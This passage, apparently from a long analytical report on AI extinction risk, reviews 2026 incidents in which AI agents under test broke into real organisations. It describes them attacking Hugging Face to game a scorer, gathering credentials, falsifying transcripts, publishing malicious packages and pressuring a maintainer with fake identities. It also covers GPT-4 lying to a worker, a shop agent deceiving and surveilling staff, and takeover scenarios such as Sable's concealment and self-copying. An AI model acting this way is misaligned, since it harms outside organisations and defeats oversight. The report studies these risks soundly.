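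Hugging Face noticed the intrusion within days, with the help of its own AI-assisted monitoring. It closed the entry points, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the exposed credentials. It also used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions in hours, which it says would usually take days. Hugging Face disclosed the attack publicly on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, recounts that OpenAI got in touch the next day as a worried customer. OpenAI began stopping the evaluation runs only on 19 July, and found the next day that the agents were its own. Hugging Face's defence may not be the only reason the attack ended, because many of the agents' runs had ended early on 12 July for reasons that METR could not establish.

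Investigators' view of the motive changed over the summer. In July, OpenAI said the agents had been looking for the test's solutions. The METR and Redwood researchers concluded that the agents had worked out how to produce the answers within hours of finding one another. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, because they expected it to reject answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check for cheating, so the attack gained them nothing. Most of the trouble came from tasks that may have had no solution. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

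The evidence about motive has limits, because the METR and Redwood team relied heavily on often unreliable AI agents to analyse about 1,300 very long transcripts. About 7% of the transcripts also contained small passages that the agents had falsified. Still, several sources support the same conclusion. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, adds that the agents seldom seemed motivated to deceive humans, as opposed to the scorer. Fortune (2026) quoted Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical review, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

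OpenAI found that some agents stopped reasoning about their own tasks and gathered access and credentials that might be useful to the group. This gives limited support to instrumental convergence. The agents did this for a few days, to pass a test, and nothing in their recorded reasoning suggests a plan for lasting power.

### The other incidents of 2026

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports six runs in which its Claude models broke into the real systems of three organisations. The earliest run dated from April and went unnoticed for about three months, until Anthropic found the six runs on 23 and 24 July. The two organisations that Anthropic could reach had not noticed the break-ins. The models were all looking for a piece of hidden information in a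 simulated network. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected, and they mistook the real systems they found for part of the exercise.

Claude Opus 4.7 reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's data, and in all four runs it carried on after recognising that the system was real. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems in about an hour before the package registry's automatic security removed it. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, then stopped on its own after concluding that the target was real.

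The package also shows that a system can affect more than it controls. One of the 15 systems belonged to a security company, and Mythos 5 later used that company's credentials to enter more of its infrastructure. Mythos 5 had not chosen the company and had no information that it existed when publishing the package.

Anthropic considers these cases closer to an operational failure than to misalignment, and the false instructions support that view for most of the behaviour. But they don't fully excuse Opus 4.7, which continued after it recognised a real company. Anthropic also says that the lengths Mythos 5 went to fell short of ideal behaviour.

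Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a different kind of failure, because it had deliberately given its agents internet access. AISI tests agents on "cyber ranges", simulated networks that they must attack over many steps. OpenAI cites AISI's results on such ranges as evidence that models like GPT-5.6 Sol can sustain long operations, and argues from the Hugging Face case that the skill carries over to real systems. In July 2026, AISI compared two ranges in 122 runs with seven models. Agents in 10 of the runs took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs.

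In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project, using invented identities to pressure a human maintainer, who refused. If the code had gone in, everyone who installed the project could have received it. Agents also left instructions on a public site that later agents found and used. The activity lasted from 25 to 28 July, when general security monitoring picked up unusual data transfers. Staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert and have found no resulting harm. They concluded that the agents were trying to solve the range, and that errors in the set-up had sometimes made it look impossible. But some agents behaved the same way when they had everything they needed, and AISI can't yet say when the agents understood that their targets were real.

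Anthropic's review found breaches in about one run in 23,500, whereas AISI's found unsanctioned actions in one run in 12. The figures can't be compared directly, because AISI counted failed attempts as well as successful ones, used hard tasks and left the internet open. They suggest that an agent's setting strongly affects whether it acts beyond its task.

OpenAI's agents also reached a government system. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, confirmed that one had read public and non-public files in the country's Medicare statistics database and written files to an internal server. *The Tireless Threat*, a newsletter article, links the breach to research tasks and reports that such activity by OpenAI's agents goes back to at least March, and that OpenAI notified the Australian authorities on 10 September. It also reports that Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems in May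 during a hacking exercise, after the testers gave a fictional target a web address that belonged to a real company. Google disclosed this on 18 September.

Meta confirmed a similar case in August. *AI agents are going rogue*, from Tom's Guide, describes how one of Meta's models broke into another company during a security test and changed its internal systems. The testing firm Irregular had accidentally left the model connected to the internet. Irregular had also run the environments in Anthropic's three incidents, so a shared supplier exposed two developers to the same kind of failure. But the incidents were not one spreading outbreak. According to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, OpenAI has said that the incidents involving AISI and Irregular were separate from its own.

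The number of organisations involved has grown as developers have searched their records. Tom's Guide reported that by 26 September OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations that its models might have affected them. On 15 October India's cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, announced that AI agents being tested had also entered Indian organisations' systems. Yeni Şafak's *India’s cybersecurity agency says AI agents breached its computer systems* adds that none of those organisations had noticed the intrusions, and that some were attacked repeatedly within days because they had not fully fixed their weaknesses.

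In the widest of these intrusions, which the security firm GreyNoise reported in September, people used AI to break into at least 440 installations of PaperCut, a print-management program, at 395 organisations in 48 countries. Eurasia Review's *The AI Agent That Reads Your Data May Belong To Someone Else* notes that the attackers had administrator rights over one American high school's network seven minutes after getting in, but that they never gained such rights at most of their victims. Shared software let the campaign reach so many organisations, as it had with NotPetya. Because people chose the targets, the campaign is better evidence about misuse than about what an agent would do by itself.

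### Wide access without lasting physical harm

These cases show that an AI system's effects can spread beyond its test setting. Agents from four developers affected real organisations without permission, and in most cases the victims learned of it from someone else. A sceptic can still argue that such effects are easy to contain, but the defences in these cases missed many of the intrusions for weeks or months.

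The cases give much less support to the idea that such effects would spread everywhere. Even the human-directed PaperCut campaign reached only 395 organisations, whereas a faulty update had earlier crashed 8.5 million computers. None of the incidents came close to causing lasting, large-scale physical harm, and NotPetya, a worm that used no AI, disrupted ports and factories far more than any of them did. The agents also depended on their developers' computers. Anthropic found that Claude had not copied itself off those computers in any of its incidents, and OpenAI could stop its agents by ending their runs once it knew what they were doing.

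The absence of physical harm is only modestly reassuring, because these agents were trying to pass tests and had no reason to damage a port or a power station. AISI also warned that in several of its cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. One of the METR and Redwood investigators, writing personally on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the Hugging Face attack "a major warning shot" and thought it might be the last. However, the tests ran without many of the safeguards that developers apply to public products, and AISI sees no clear sign of similar behaviour in ordinary use.

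## From computers to the physical world: people, money and robots

An old objection to the extinction claim is that software has no body. The agents that broke into Hugging Face could read files and run code, but they couldn't turn a valve or carry a box. This limits a program on its own, but people act on emails, banks carry out payments that a computer approves, and machines move when software instructs them to. An AI could therefore act on the physical world by persuading people, by paying them or holding authority over them, or by operating machines. These routes give it different amounts of control, and today all of them depend on people who keep the computers running.

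### Persuading people

Before capable chatbots existed, people already worried that an AI could persuade humans to release it from confinement. In 2002, Eliezer Yudkowsky twice played a confined AI in private text conversations, and both times the person playing the guard agreed to release him. He never published the transcripts. The episode is part of the idea's history but isn't evidence for it, because a human played the AI and the guards risked nothing real.

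In a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the more testable prediction that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans, especially teams with simple automated tools, at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. They distinguish a system's capability from its power, and they think AI far surpasses people only at the few tasks, such as chess, where human limits like speed matter a great deal. In persuasion, they argue, chance decides much of the outcome and trained people already perform close to the limit. A reply on the forum LessWrong, *AI is not normal technology*, predicted that evidence would falsify their claim.

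The best evidence so far comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. A program randomly assigned each participant to an AI persuader, a human persuader, or a control chat with an AI about a non-political topic. Nobody told the participants whether they were talking to a person.

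Most groups of human persuaders competed for a top prize of £1,000. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, chose the proposals they expected to argue best, and spent about eight paid hours preparing. The table shows, in percentage points, how far each group moved opinion compared with the control chat and how much further AI moved it.

| Human persuaders | Number | Effect on agreement | AI's lead |
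|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited people | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. The coaching may have helped a little, but the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

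AI's lead seems to come from the amount of information it supplies. Debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its persuasive effect better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants were poor at noticing which claims were false. These results count against part of Narayanan and Kapoor's reasoning, because speed mattered in persuasion as well as in chess. However, the experiments didn't test the teams with tools that Narayanan and Kapoor had in mind, and the software even stopped the human persuaders from pasting in prepared answers.

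The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants talked with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 or with one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years, and then chose how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity. Compared with the control chat, the AI raised an extra 21.3 pence per participant, more than three times the canvassers' extra 6.6 pence.

Giving to charity is not the same as acting against one's own interest. The participants risked at most a pound they had just received, for a cause that many people support without persuasion and few would regret supporting. Narayanan and Kapoor had already made this criticism of an earlier experiment, in which people could give up a £20 bonus. A proper test would require people to risk something they depend on, such as their savings or their job, for a purpose they would reject if they understood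 it. Such a test would be hard to run ethically. The donations make it harder to believe that professionals are close to the limit of persuasion in general, but they do not refute the narrower prediction.

The effects also faded. When the team contacted participants again in September 2026, AI's effect among those who answered the policy questions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 over five to ten months. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which the team could not distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation. Fading matters little if a system needs someone to do one thing today, but much more if its plan depends on people staying loyal for years. Nobody has yet tested whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect.

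An AI would not have to persuade any particular person. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of n independent attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^n

With a success rate of one in a thousand, 5,000 conversations give a 99% chance of finding at least one willing person. But if one person in a hundred reports the conversation, those 5,000 conversations also produce about 50 reports. Some targets refuse, as the open-source maintainer in the AISI incident did. Hackenburg and colleagues add that verification systems control access to many of the places where an AI might meet its targets, and that people outside a paid survey seldom spend 14 minutes talking to a stranger.

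A larger problem with relying on the prediction for confidence is that people can help with a harmful plan without believing they are acting against their own interests. In a test that OpenAI described in 2023, GPT-4 asked a freelance worker to solve a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model claimed to have a vision impairment, and the worker helped. Researchers had assisted the model with parts of the task, but a false explanation was enough to persuade the worker to do an ordinary small job.

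### Paying people and holding authority over them

Since 2025, several trials have given AI agents money to spend and businesses to run. Anthropic let a version of Claude, nicknamed Claudius, run a small shop in its San Francisco office. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that in the first phase Claudius lost money, said it was a human wearing a blue blazer, and let employees talk it into selling tungsten cubes at a heavy loss. Newer models and better tools made the shop profitable in the second phase, but The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* reported that Claudius still made legal mistakes and customers still manipulated it. Claudius once offered to hire a security guard for less than California's minimum wage. A similar agent ran a vending machine at the *Wall Street Journal*, where reporters quickly manipulated it, according to Retail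 Customer Experience's *Andon launches AI-run store in San Francisco* (2026).

In April 2026, Andon Labs, a start-up that worked on the vending trials, opened a shop run by an agent called Luna. The company signed a three-year lease and left the products, prices, opening hours and décor to the agent. Luna advertised for staff, interviewed candidates by phone and chose whom to hire, according to Blooloop, which relied on the company's account. Luna hired two full-time workers. An agent at a café run by the same company recruited a barista in much the same way, according to Fortune (2026).

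These agents got physical work done by hiring people who answered an advertisement and did a normal job for normal pay. The agents were less good at using their authority. Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) describes one failure in its title. OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), an AI incident database entry with an AI-generated summary, adds that Luna made false statements about its actions, watched its staff, and mistakenly tried to hire somebody in Afghanistan.

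Luna's authority also came from Andon Labs. The company held the lease and formally employed the workers, with guaranteed pay and legal protection, so it could overrule or dismiss Luna at any time. A bank can similarly freeze an account. An agent with stolen credentials or its own money would be harder to dismiss, and the agents in the Hugging Face case did collect credentials. But such an agent would still depend on sellers, landlords and employees, who can stop cooperating and are more likely to do so as its requests become stranger.

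Trade between agents removes some of these people from individual decisions. Anthropic's *project deal* (2026) describes a trial in which Claude agents bargained over real goods for their users. One agent, whose user had let it buy itself a present for less than $5, offered $3 for 19 ping-pong balls. The stakes were small, but the same arrangement matters at larger scale because a user who sets only a budget doesn't see each purchase before the agent makes it.

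None of these trials tested whether workers would keep working if their tasks began to look harmful. The shops were small, their purpose was obvious, and the companies running them were watching for mistakes. An AI running a large organisation could divide the work so that few employees understood the whole, as human organisations often do. But a large organisation would also create more records and have more people who might notice something wrong. The trials are good evidence that an AI can find people to do ordinary physical work, but they provide almost no evidence that it could direct thousands of people to carry out a plan they would oppose.

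### Operating machines

Robots would let an AI act without a person's consent at each step. In the RAND paper *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) warn that millions of robots, including self-driving vehicles, drones, and household and business robots, may be "a software update away from embodying AI-enabled adversaries". Many copies of a product run the same software, so a single flaw could affect all of them at once, as in the CrowdStrike outage. A hijacked robot would already have access to the building, as a dishonest employee does.

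In the paper, the scale of the possible harm depends on who is responsible. An individual might use hijacked machines to stalk or assault someone, and an organised group might run a campaign of terror. A hostile state, or a misaligned AI with general human-level ability, might coordinate attacks on infrastructure across a whole region. In the paper's main example, an attack on the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach puts a million people in direct danger and disrupts a third of US container shipping. Vermeer and colleagues also point out that repairs might be slow if robots had already replaced the workers who knew how to do them.

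The scenario is based on reasoning, and the paper reports no test in which anyone took over a large fleet. Such a takeover would be a terrible disaster, but a million people are about one in 8,000 of the world's population. The authors expect the benefits of robots to outweigh the risks in most settings. They recommend building machines for narrow purposes, requiring strong security and banning the most dangerous combinations of abilities, though they admit that most of these restrictions would have an economic cost.

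The International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.66 million industrial robots at work at the end of 2024, 9% more than a year earlier. Most are mechanical arms that repeat a few movements in a fixed place, so an attacker who hijacked one could affect little beyond its workstation. Humanoid robots, which could in principle use tools and buildings designed for people, are far rarer. The research firm Omdia estimated that manufacturers shipped about 13,000 in 2025.

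Their abilities were also limited. In November 2025 the American company Figure reported that its humanoids had worked for more than 1,250 hours at a BMW factory, loading sheet-metal parts for welding. The forearm failed more often than any other component, and engineers had to redesign it. The robots were doing one repetitive task in a place that people had prepared, with people on hand for repairs. Restoring a damaged substation takes a much wider range of skills. Better AI models can improve a robot's judgement through a software update, but stronger hands and longer-lasting joints require new hardware.

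### Whether an AI could keep running without people

An AI that killed or lost its human workforce would have to maintain itself. A separate RAND study lists the ability to operate without human maintainers as one of four conditions for an AI to cause extinction. How long existing machines would last depends on which part fails first.

Cooling and power would fail soonest. A densely packed server room can overheat within minutes if its cooling stops. Data centres have backup generators, but typically store only enough fuel for about a day to a few days. The public grid needs operators, repair crews and a steady supply of gas or coal. Nuclear reactors can run for 18 to 24 months without refuelling, but they normally shut down when they lose their connection to the grid. Hydroelectric, wind and solar plants could run longest unattended. Nobody has tested how long a large grid would last without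 staff, but an AI could not safely count on most of it running for more than days or weeks.

The chips themselves would last longer. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model in 2024 on 16,384 processors, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. Faulty processors and their memory caused about 220 of them. If each of these had meant a permanent loss, about 9% of the processors would fail in a year, and the number still working after t years would be roughly

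N(t) = N(0) × e^(−0.09t)

Half the processors would remain after about eight years and a tenth after about 25. These estimates are rough. More could survive, since some of the faulty processors probably worked again after a restart, and lightly used chips last longer. But hardware fails faster as it ages, and pumps, power supplies and network equipment fail too.

A much smaller system could keep running for longer. A server with eight advanced processors draws roughly 10 to 15 kilowatts, which a modest solar field with batteries can supply. With a warehouse of spare parts and robots able to install them, an AI might keep a few servers going for decades. It would have very little influence, though, because a few servers can't run a civilisation's industry.

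Replacing the chips is much harder than storing them. Making the most advanced ones requires lithography machines from a single Dutch company, ASML. Each machine has about 100,000 parts from a large network of specialised suppliers. The industry also needs extremely pure quartz for the crucibles used to melt silicon, and most of it comes from around Spruce Pine, a small town in North Carolina. Hurricane Helene stopped the mines there for weeks in 2024, until people restored power and cleared the roads. Each supplier has suppliers of its own, and the whole chain depends on mines, ships, refineries and a very large number of human workers.

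Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues base an argument against extinction on this dependence, in an essay published in the magazine *Noema* after the extinction statement of May 2023. They argue that AI doesn't compete with people for resources, because people supply it with energy, materials and chips. A superintelligence would presumably recognise this and try to preserve humanity. It might find people superfluous only if mining, shipping, power stations, chip factories, data centres and the logistics connecting them became fully automated. They expect that to take a long time, partly because robotics advances more slowly than software, and they describe each major step as a natural point for people to intervene.

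The argument is strong against a planned, sudden attack by present-day AI, because such an attack would also disable the AI, but it is weaker in other cases. It assumes that the system acts to preserve itself and correctly judges how much it depends on people. A system pursuing a short task, or one that misjudged its dependence, might do enormous harm before it stopped working. A system that needs workers also does not necessarily need eight billion people, or need them to be free. And the dependence lasts only while people still do the work. Richards and colleagues accept most of this last point, since their case rests on full automation being far away and easy to see coming.

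Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance at Georgia Tech, questions whether an AI would try to become independent. In his 2025 *Journal of Cyber Policy* article, *Artificial General Intelligence*, he rejects the assumption that superior calculation would give a machine power over physical resources. According to Georgia Tech's summary, he argues that AI always works towards a goal people have given it, and that apparent disobedience comes from inconsistent instructions. His example is an AI in a boat-racing game that earned more points by circling than by finishing the race. The diagnosis is plausible but only partly reassuring, because the AI pursued the wrong result very effectively, and a system with a faulty goal can do the same outside a game if it has the means.

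### How quickly robots could build their own industry

Researchers at Forethought, a non-profit that studies the transition to advanced AI, dispute the assumption that automation will be slow. They describe an "industrial explosion", in which robots build factories that build more robots. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill divide it into three phases. At first, AI directs human workers and makes them far more productive. Then robots and automated factories copy themselves without human labour. Eventually, manufacturing with atomic precision makes copying even faster. They also discuss a case for physical industry doubling every week, and the natural resources that might limit it.

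How long it would take to build a robot for every person depends mainly on how quickly the number of robots doubles. Going from 4.66 million robots to eight billion takes just under 11 doublings. At 2024's growth rate of 9%, the number doubles every eight years, so this would take about 86 years. *The industrial explosion*, an earlier Forethought essay, argues that fully automated industry could copy itself about once a year with present physical technology, which would cut the time to about 11 years. With weekly doublings, it would take about 11 weeks.

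The essay also predicts that growth will accelerate, because robots become cheaper and better with experience. It estimates that the number of robots will double one to five times before their growth rate doubles. If the number starts out doubling once a year, it would reach eight billion in just under eight years at the slow end of that range (five doublings) and in about two years at the fast end (one doubling).

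Energy sets a limit that experience alone may not remove. One reader of the essay objected that it could be seriously underestimating the shortest possible doubling time for a self-copying factory that runs on solar panels. A simple calculation supports the objection. Suppose a panel takes a time T to generate as much energy as its manufacture used. If all the energy from existing panels goes into making new ones, total capacity doubles in

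T × ln 2 ≈ 0.69 × T

Today's solar panels take very roughly a year to generate as much energy as was used to make them, so their capacity could double about every eight months at best. The factory must also produce robots, buildings and chips, which slows its growth further. Doubling in a week would require panels that generate that energy in about ten days, or a different source of power. Some plants and microbes grow that fast, so it is physically possible, but no existing industry grows nearly as fast.

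The first phase Forethought describes, in which AI directs human labour, also supports part of the sceptics' case. AI would depend on more human cooperation in that phase than it does now, and the dependence would end only when robots could do every essential job. An economy in which robots do 99% of the work could be highly productive and still break down within years of losing its people if the remaining 1% includes repairing lithography machines. A system that could recognise this and had a goal of continuing to operate would have a reason to keep those people alive until robots could replace them.

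## Whether greater intelligence brings power over the world

An AI working through people, money or robots would face familiar obstacles. Workers can quit, banks can freeze accounts, and factories take time to build. Supporters of the extinction claim often reply that a sufficiently intelligent system would get round these obstacles in ways nobody has thought of. Whether it could do so depends on how far intelligence can make up for a lack of allies, equipment and time.

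### The argument from superior skill

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares describe intelligence as the ability to predict the world and steer it. They argue that humans dominate chimpanzees, which are stronger, because humans are better at both. Machines could become much better at both than humans are. A neuron fires at most a few hundred times a second, while a transistor can switch billions of times. Developers can also copy a trained system in minutes, whereas training a human expert takes decades.

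*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* illustrates its argument with a scenario about a fictional AI called Sable. Sable's developer, Galvanic, sets it to work overnight on hard mathematical problems, and Sable concludes that it could pursue its aims better without supervision. It hides this conclusion, copies itself onto computers that Galvanic doesn't control, obtains money, and recruits people who mostly don't know whom they are working for. Later it starts a pandemic that leaves the survivors dependent on AI for medicine and to do the work of those who have died. Robots gradually take over the economy. Sable eventually develops technology far beyond anything humans have, and the remaining people die as it converts the Earth to its own uses.

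Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect events to follow this story. They compare the situation to a beginner's game against a top chess engine, where anyone can predict that the engine will win without being able to predict the moves. Yudkowsky made a related point in 2022, using an air conditioner as his example. A thirteenth-century engineer who saw the full design still wouldn't understand why the air came out cold, because the design relies on a relation between pressure and temperature that nobody had yet discovered. A superintelligence might likewise use regularities in nature that people haven't discovered.

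That is possible, but hard to weigh. Confidence in the chess engine comes from a long record of games, nearly all of which began with equal forces. No such record exists for contests between a superintelligence and humanity, and the AI would begin with far fewer resources.

### Karnofsky's argument from numbers

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, thinks AI could defeat humanity without being superintelligent. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog Cold Takes, he considers systems that can do whatever a person could do while working remotely, and assumes for the sake of argument that they coordinate to overthrow humanity. He argues that they would win by outnumbering people and acquiring more resources.

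His estimate of their number relies on the fact that training an AI system takes far more computation than running it. He assumes that training the first human-level system takes 10^30 arithmetic operations, and that running one copy takes 10^14 operations a second. The computation used for training could therefore run a single copy for

10^30 / 10^14 = 10^16 seconds ≈ 317 million years

or 317 million copies for one year. That is about 6% of the world's working-age population, and Karnofsky points out that it is more than 100 times the size of the US armed forces. The copies could then earn money to rent more computers and look for ways to run more efficiently. He compares them to a planet of highly skilled people whose only connection to Earth is the internet.

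The result changes in proportion to either assumption. His figure for the computation needed to run the system is a tenth of the central estimate in his source, a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated that training Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 operations.

| Assumptions | Copies that could run for a year |
|---|---|
| Karnofsky's figures | 317 million |
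| Running cost ten times higher | 32 million |
| Training run the size of Grok 4's | 158,000 |

The copies would also need a lot of hardware. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs at most about 10^15 operations a second and draws roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking. Running 317 million copies at once would take about 32 million of these chips and 44 gigawatts, close to a tenth of average US electricity use. Better chips would lower these figures, but this many copies would still occupy many large, conspicuous buildings.

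Karnofsky expects people to build most of this hardware because the AIs' work would be profitable. The AIs would behave well until they had somewhere safe from shutdown, perhaps property that human allies had rented for them. If people restricted AI instead, a single escaped copy might find plenty of unused computing power to rent. He thinks a balance of power between different companies' systems wouldn't help if the AIs sided with one another.

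The argument depends mainly on coordination between copies, not on speculation about superhuman genius. In the Hugging Face incident, about 1,200 agents organised themselves within days, though they shared a task and a developer. Hundreds of millions of copies would have to keep a common purpose secret while doing ordinary jobs for people with conflicting interests. Copies of one model would also share its blind spots, so a weakness people found in one would probably exist in all of them.

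### Why more intelligence might not mean more power

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, disputes the link between intelligence and power in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (2014), a review of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Bostrom argues that a fairly small increase in brain size and complexity gave humans enormous power. Davis replies that a much larger increase before humans appeared had no such effect. Bostrom compares a superintelligence and a person to a person and a mouse, but Davis suggests that an elephant and a mouse might be a better comparison, since elephants don't rule over mice even though their brains are thousands of times larger.

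Davis also objects to treating greater speed as greater intelligence. If one machine runs ten times as fast as another, the slower machine can do everything the faster one can, given ten times as long. *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, says that Davis attributes stronger claims to Bostrom than Bostrom makes, such as that intelligence could be infinite or bring omnipotence. That complaint may be fair, but it doesn't settle how much power a given gain in intelligence would bring.

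The web developer Maciej Cegłowski made the same objection humorously in a 2016 talk, *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People*. He said Stephen Hawking could not have got an unwilling cat into a carrier, however well he understood cats. He also cited the Australian soldiers with machine guns who failed in the 1930s to defeat the emus damaging farmers' crops. His other example was the television comedy *Gilligan's Island*, in which a brilliant professor stranded with a few companions never manages to build a working boat, because the knowledge and tools for making things are spread across a whole civilisation.

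These examples have obvious replies. Hawking could have asked somebody else to pick up the cat. After the soldiers gave up, the Australian authorities offered farmers a bounty on emus, and farmers claimed 57,034 bounties in six months of 1934. The more intelligent side did better once it changed its method and recruited helpers. But emus still live across most of Australia, so a successful campaign against a species can fall far short of extinction.

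Narayanan and Kapoor, in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, define power as the ability to modify one's environment, and argue that people get it from technology. Human biology has hardly changed since prehistoric times. *Homo sapiens* is about 300,000 years old, but farming began only about 12,000 years ago. Modern people, who can alter the planet's climate, would count as superintelligent compared with prehistoric people. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that AI is another technology that adds to human power, and they see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people acting with AI's help.

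The history is convincing, but the conclusion doesn't always follow. AI makes people more powerful only if it does what they want. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that a human chess player with an engine can hardly do better than copy its moves. In any field where that became true, the human would add little, and the team's power would depend on the AI's aims.

### Chess at a handicap

Handicap chess provides a measurable test of how much skill can make up for missing resources. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine, plays online against people after giving up one or more of its pieces at the start. Chess ratings then put a number on the skill needed to offset the loss. If one player's rating is D points higher than the other's, that player should score

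1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

of the available points. An advantage of 200 points gives 76%, and one of 600 points gives 97%. A typical international master has a rating of about 2400, and a typical grandmaster about 2500.

For decades, a master with an extra rook could expect to beat any opponent in a slow game. On 29 November 2025, strong players in Jerusalem tested this in 31 games against the chess engine Leela, which started each game without a rook. The players had 90 minutes per game plus 30 seconds a move, while Leela ran on a home computer, moved at the pace of fast chess, and played up to 12 games at once. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports that Leela won 18 games, drew 8 and lost 5. It scored 71% of the points against players with an average rating of 2166, so a player rated about 2321 would have scored evenly against it. Every player who beat Leela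 played with at least 97% accuracy, as measured by another engine, and some players lost with 92%.

Time made a large difference. The table shows the project's estimates, based on various results, of the human rating at which a match should be even.

| What Leela gives up | The human's time | Rating for an even match |
|---|---|---|
| A knight | 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | about 2600 |
| A rook | 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | about 2400 |
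| A rook | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | about 2900 |
| A queen, in return for a knight | 3 minutes, plus 1 second a move | about 2600 |

In very fast games, the chess engine Leela can give up a rook and still beat most of the world's best players. In slow games, giving up a rook instead of a knight lowers its rating by about 200 points. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a prize for beating Leela in a series of fast games in which it gave up its queen for a knight. After hundreds of games against masters and grandmasters, only Jeffery Xiong, one of the world's strongest fast players, came out ahead, by 20 to 14. Leela had earlier given up a knight in somewhat slower games against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman and won 14, drawn 2 and lost 2, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games* (2024).

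These results count against Davis's remark that speed only saves time. He is right about problems that can wait for an answer, but in a contest, the side that thinks faster gets more done before the other can respond. To hold Leela level at rook odds, a human player with a few minutes needs a rating about 500 points higher than one with 90 minutes. Leela wins by creating complications and waiting for its opponent to make a mistake. Sadler, an English grandmaster, explains that at a handicap, finding the best moves matters much less than keeping up the tension, even if that means giving away still more material.

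Chess favours this kind of skill. Both players see the whole board, the rules never change, and the developers could train special versions of Leela for handicap games, which had played over a million games against people by December 2025. An AI trying to take over the world would get no practice games, and it couldn't see everything its opponents were doing. People could also bring in help, change the rules or switch off the computer, none of which a chess player may do.

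Even in chess, skill can't offset every disadvantage, since an engine with only its king can never win. Nobody knows whether an AI's starting position in the world would be more like missing a rook or missing every piece but the king. The comparison understates an AI's prospects in one respect, because a chess player can't buy or invent extra pieces. But human players found it fairly easy to draw with Leela by repeating moves, and a draw in a struggle over extinction would leave people alive.

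The Spanish conquests in the Americas are a rougher comparison. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro and 168 men captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the AI Futures Project, argued in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020) that a small group with modest advantages in technology and experience can defeat a much larger society. Critics point to smallpox, an Inca civil war, and the many thousands of Indigenous allies who did much of the fighting. Kokotajlo counts the recruitment of allies as part of the conquerors' skill, and notes that disease didn't help the Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque in the Indian Ocean. But the conquerors weren't more intelligent than the people they defeated, so the cases are evidence about technology and political opportunity more than about intelligence. They also ended in conquest rather than extinction, and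 many descendants of the conquered peoples are alive today.

### How far ahead anyone can predict

Some systems resist prediction because tiny errors in measuring them grow exponentially. The weather is the standard example. Suppose errors in a forecast double every two days. If e is the error in today's measurements and E is the largest error that still leaves the forecast useful, the forecast lasts for

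2 × log₂(E/e) days

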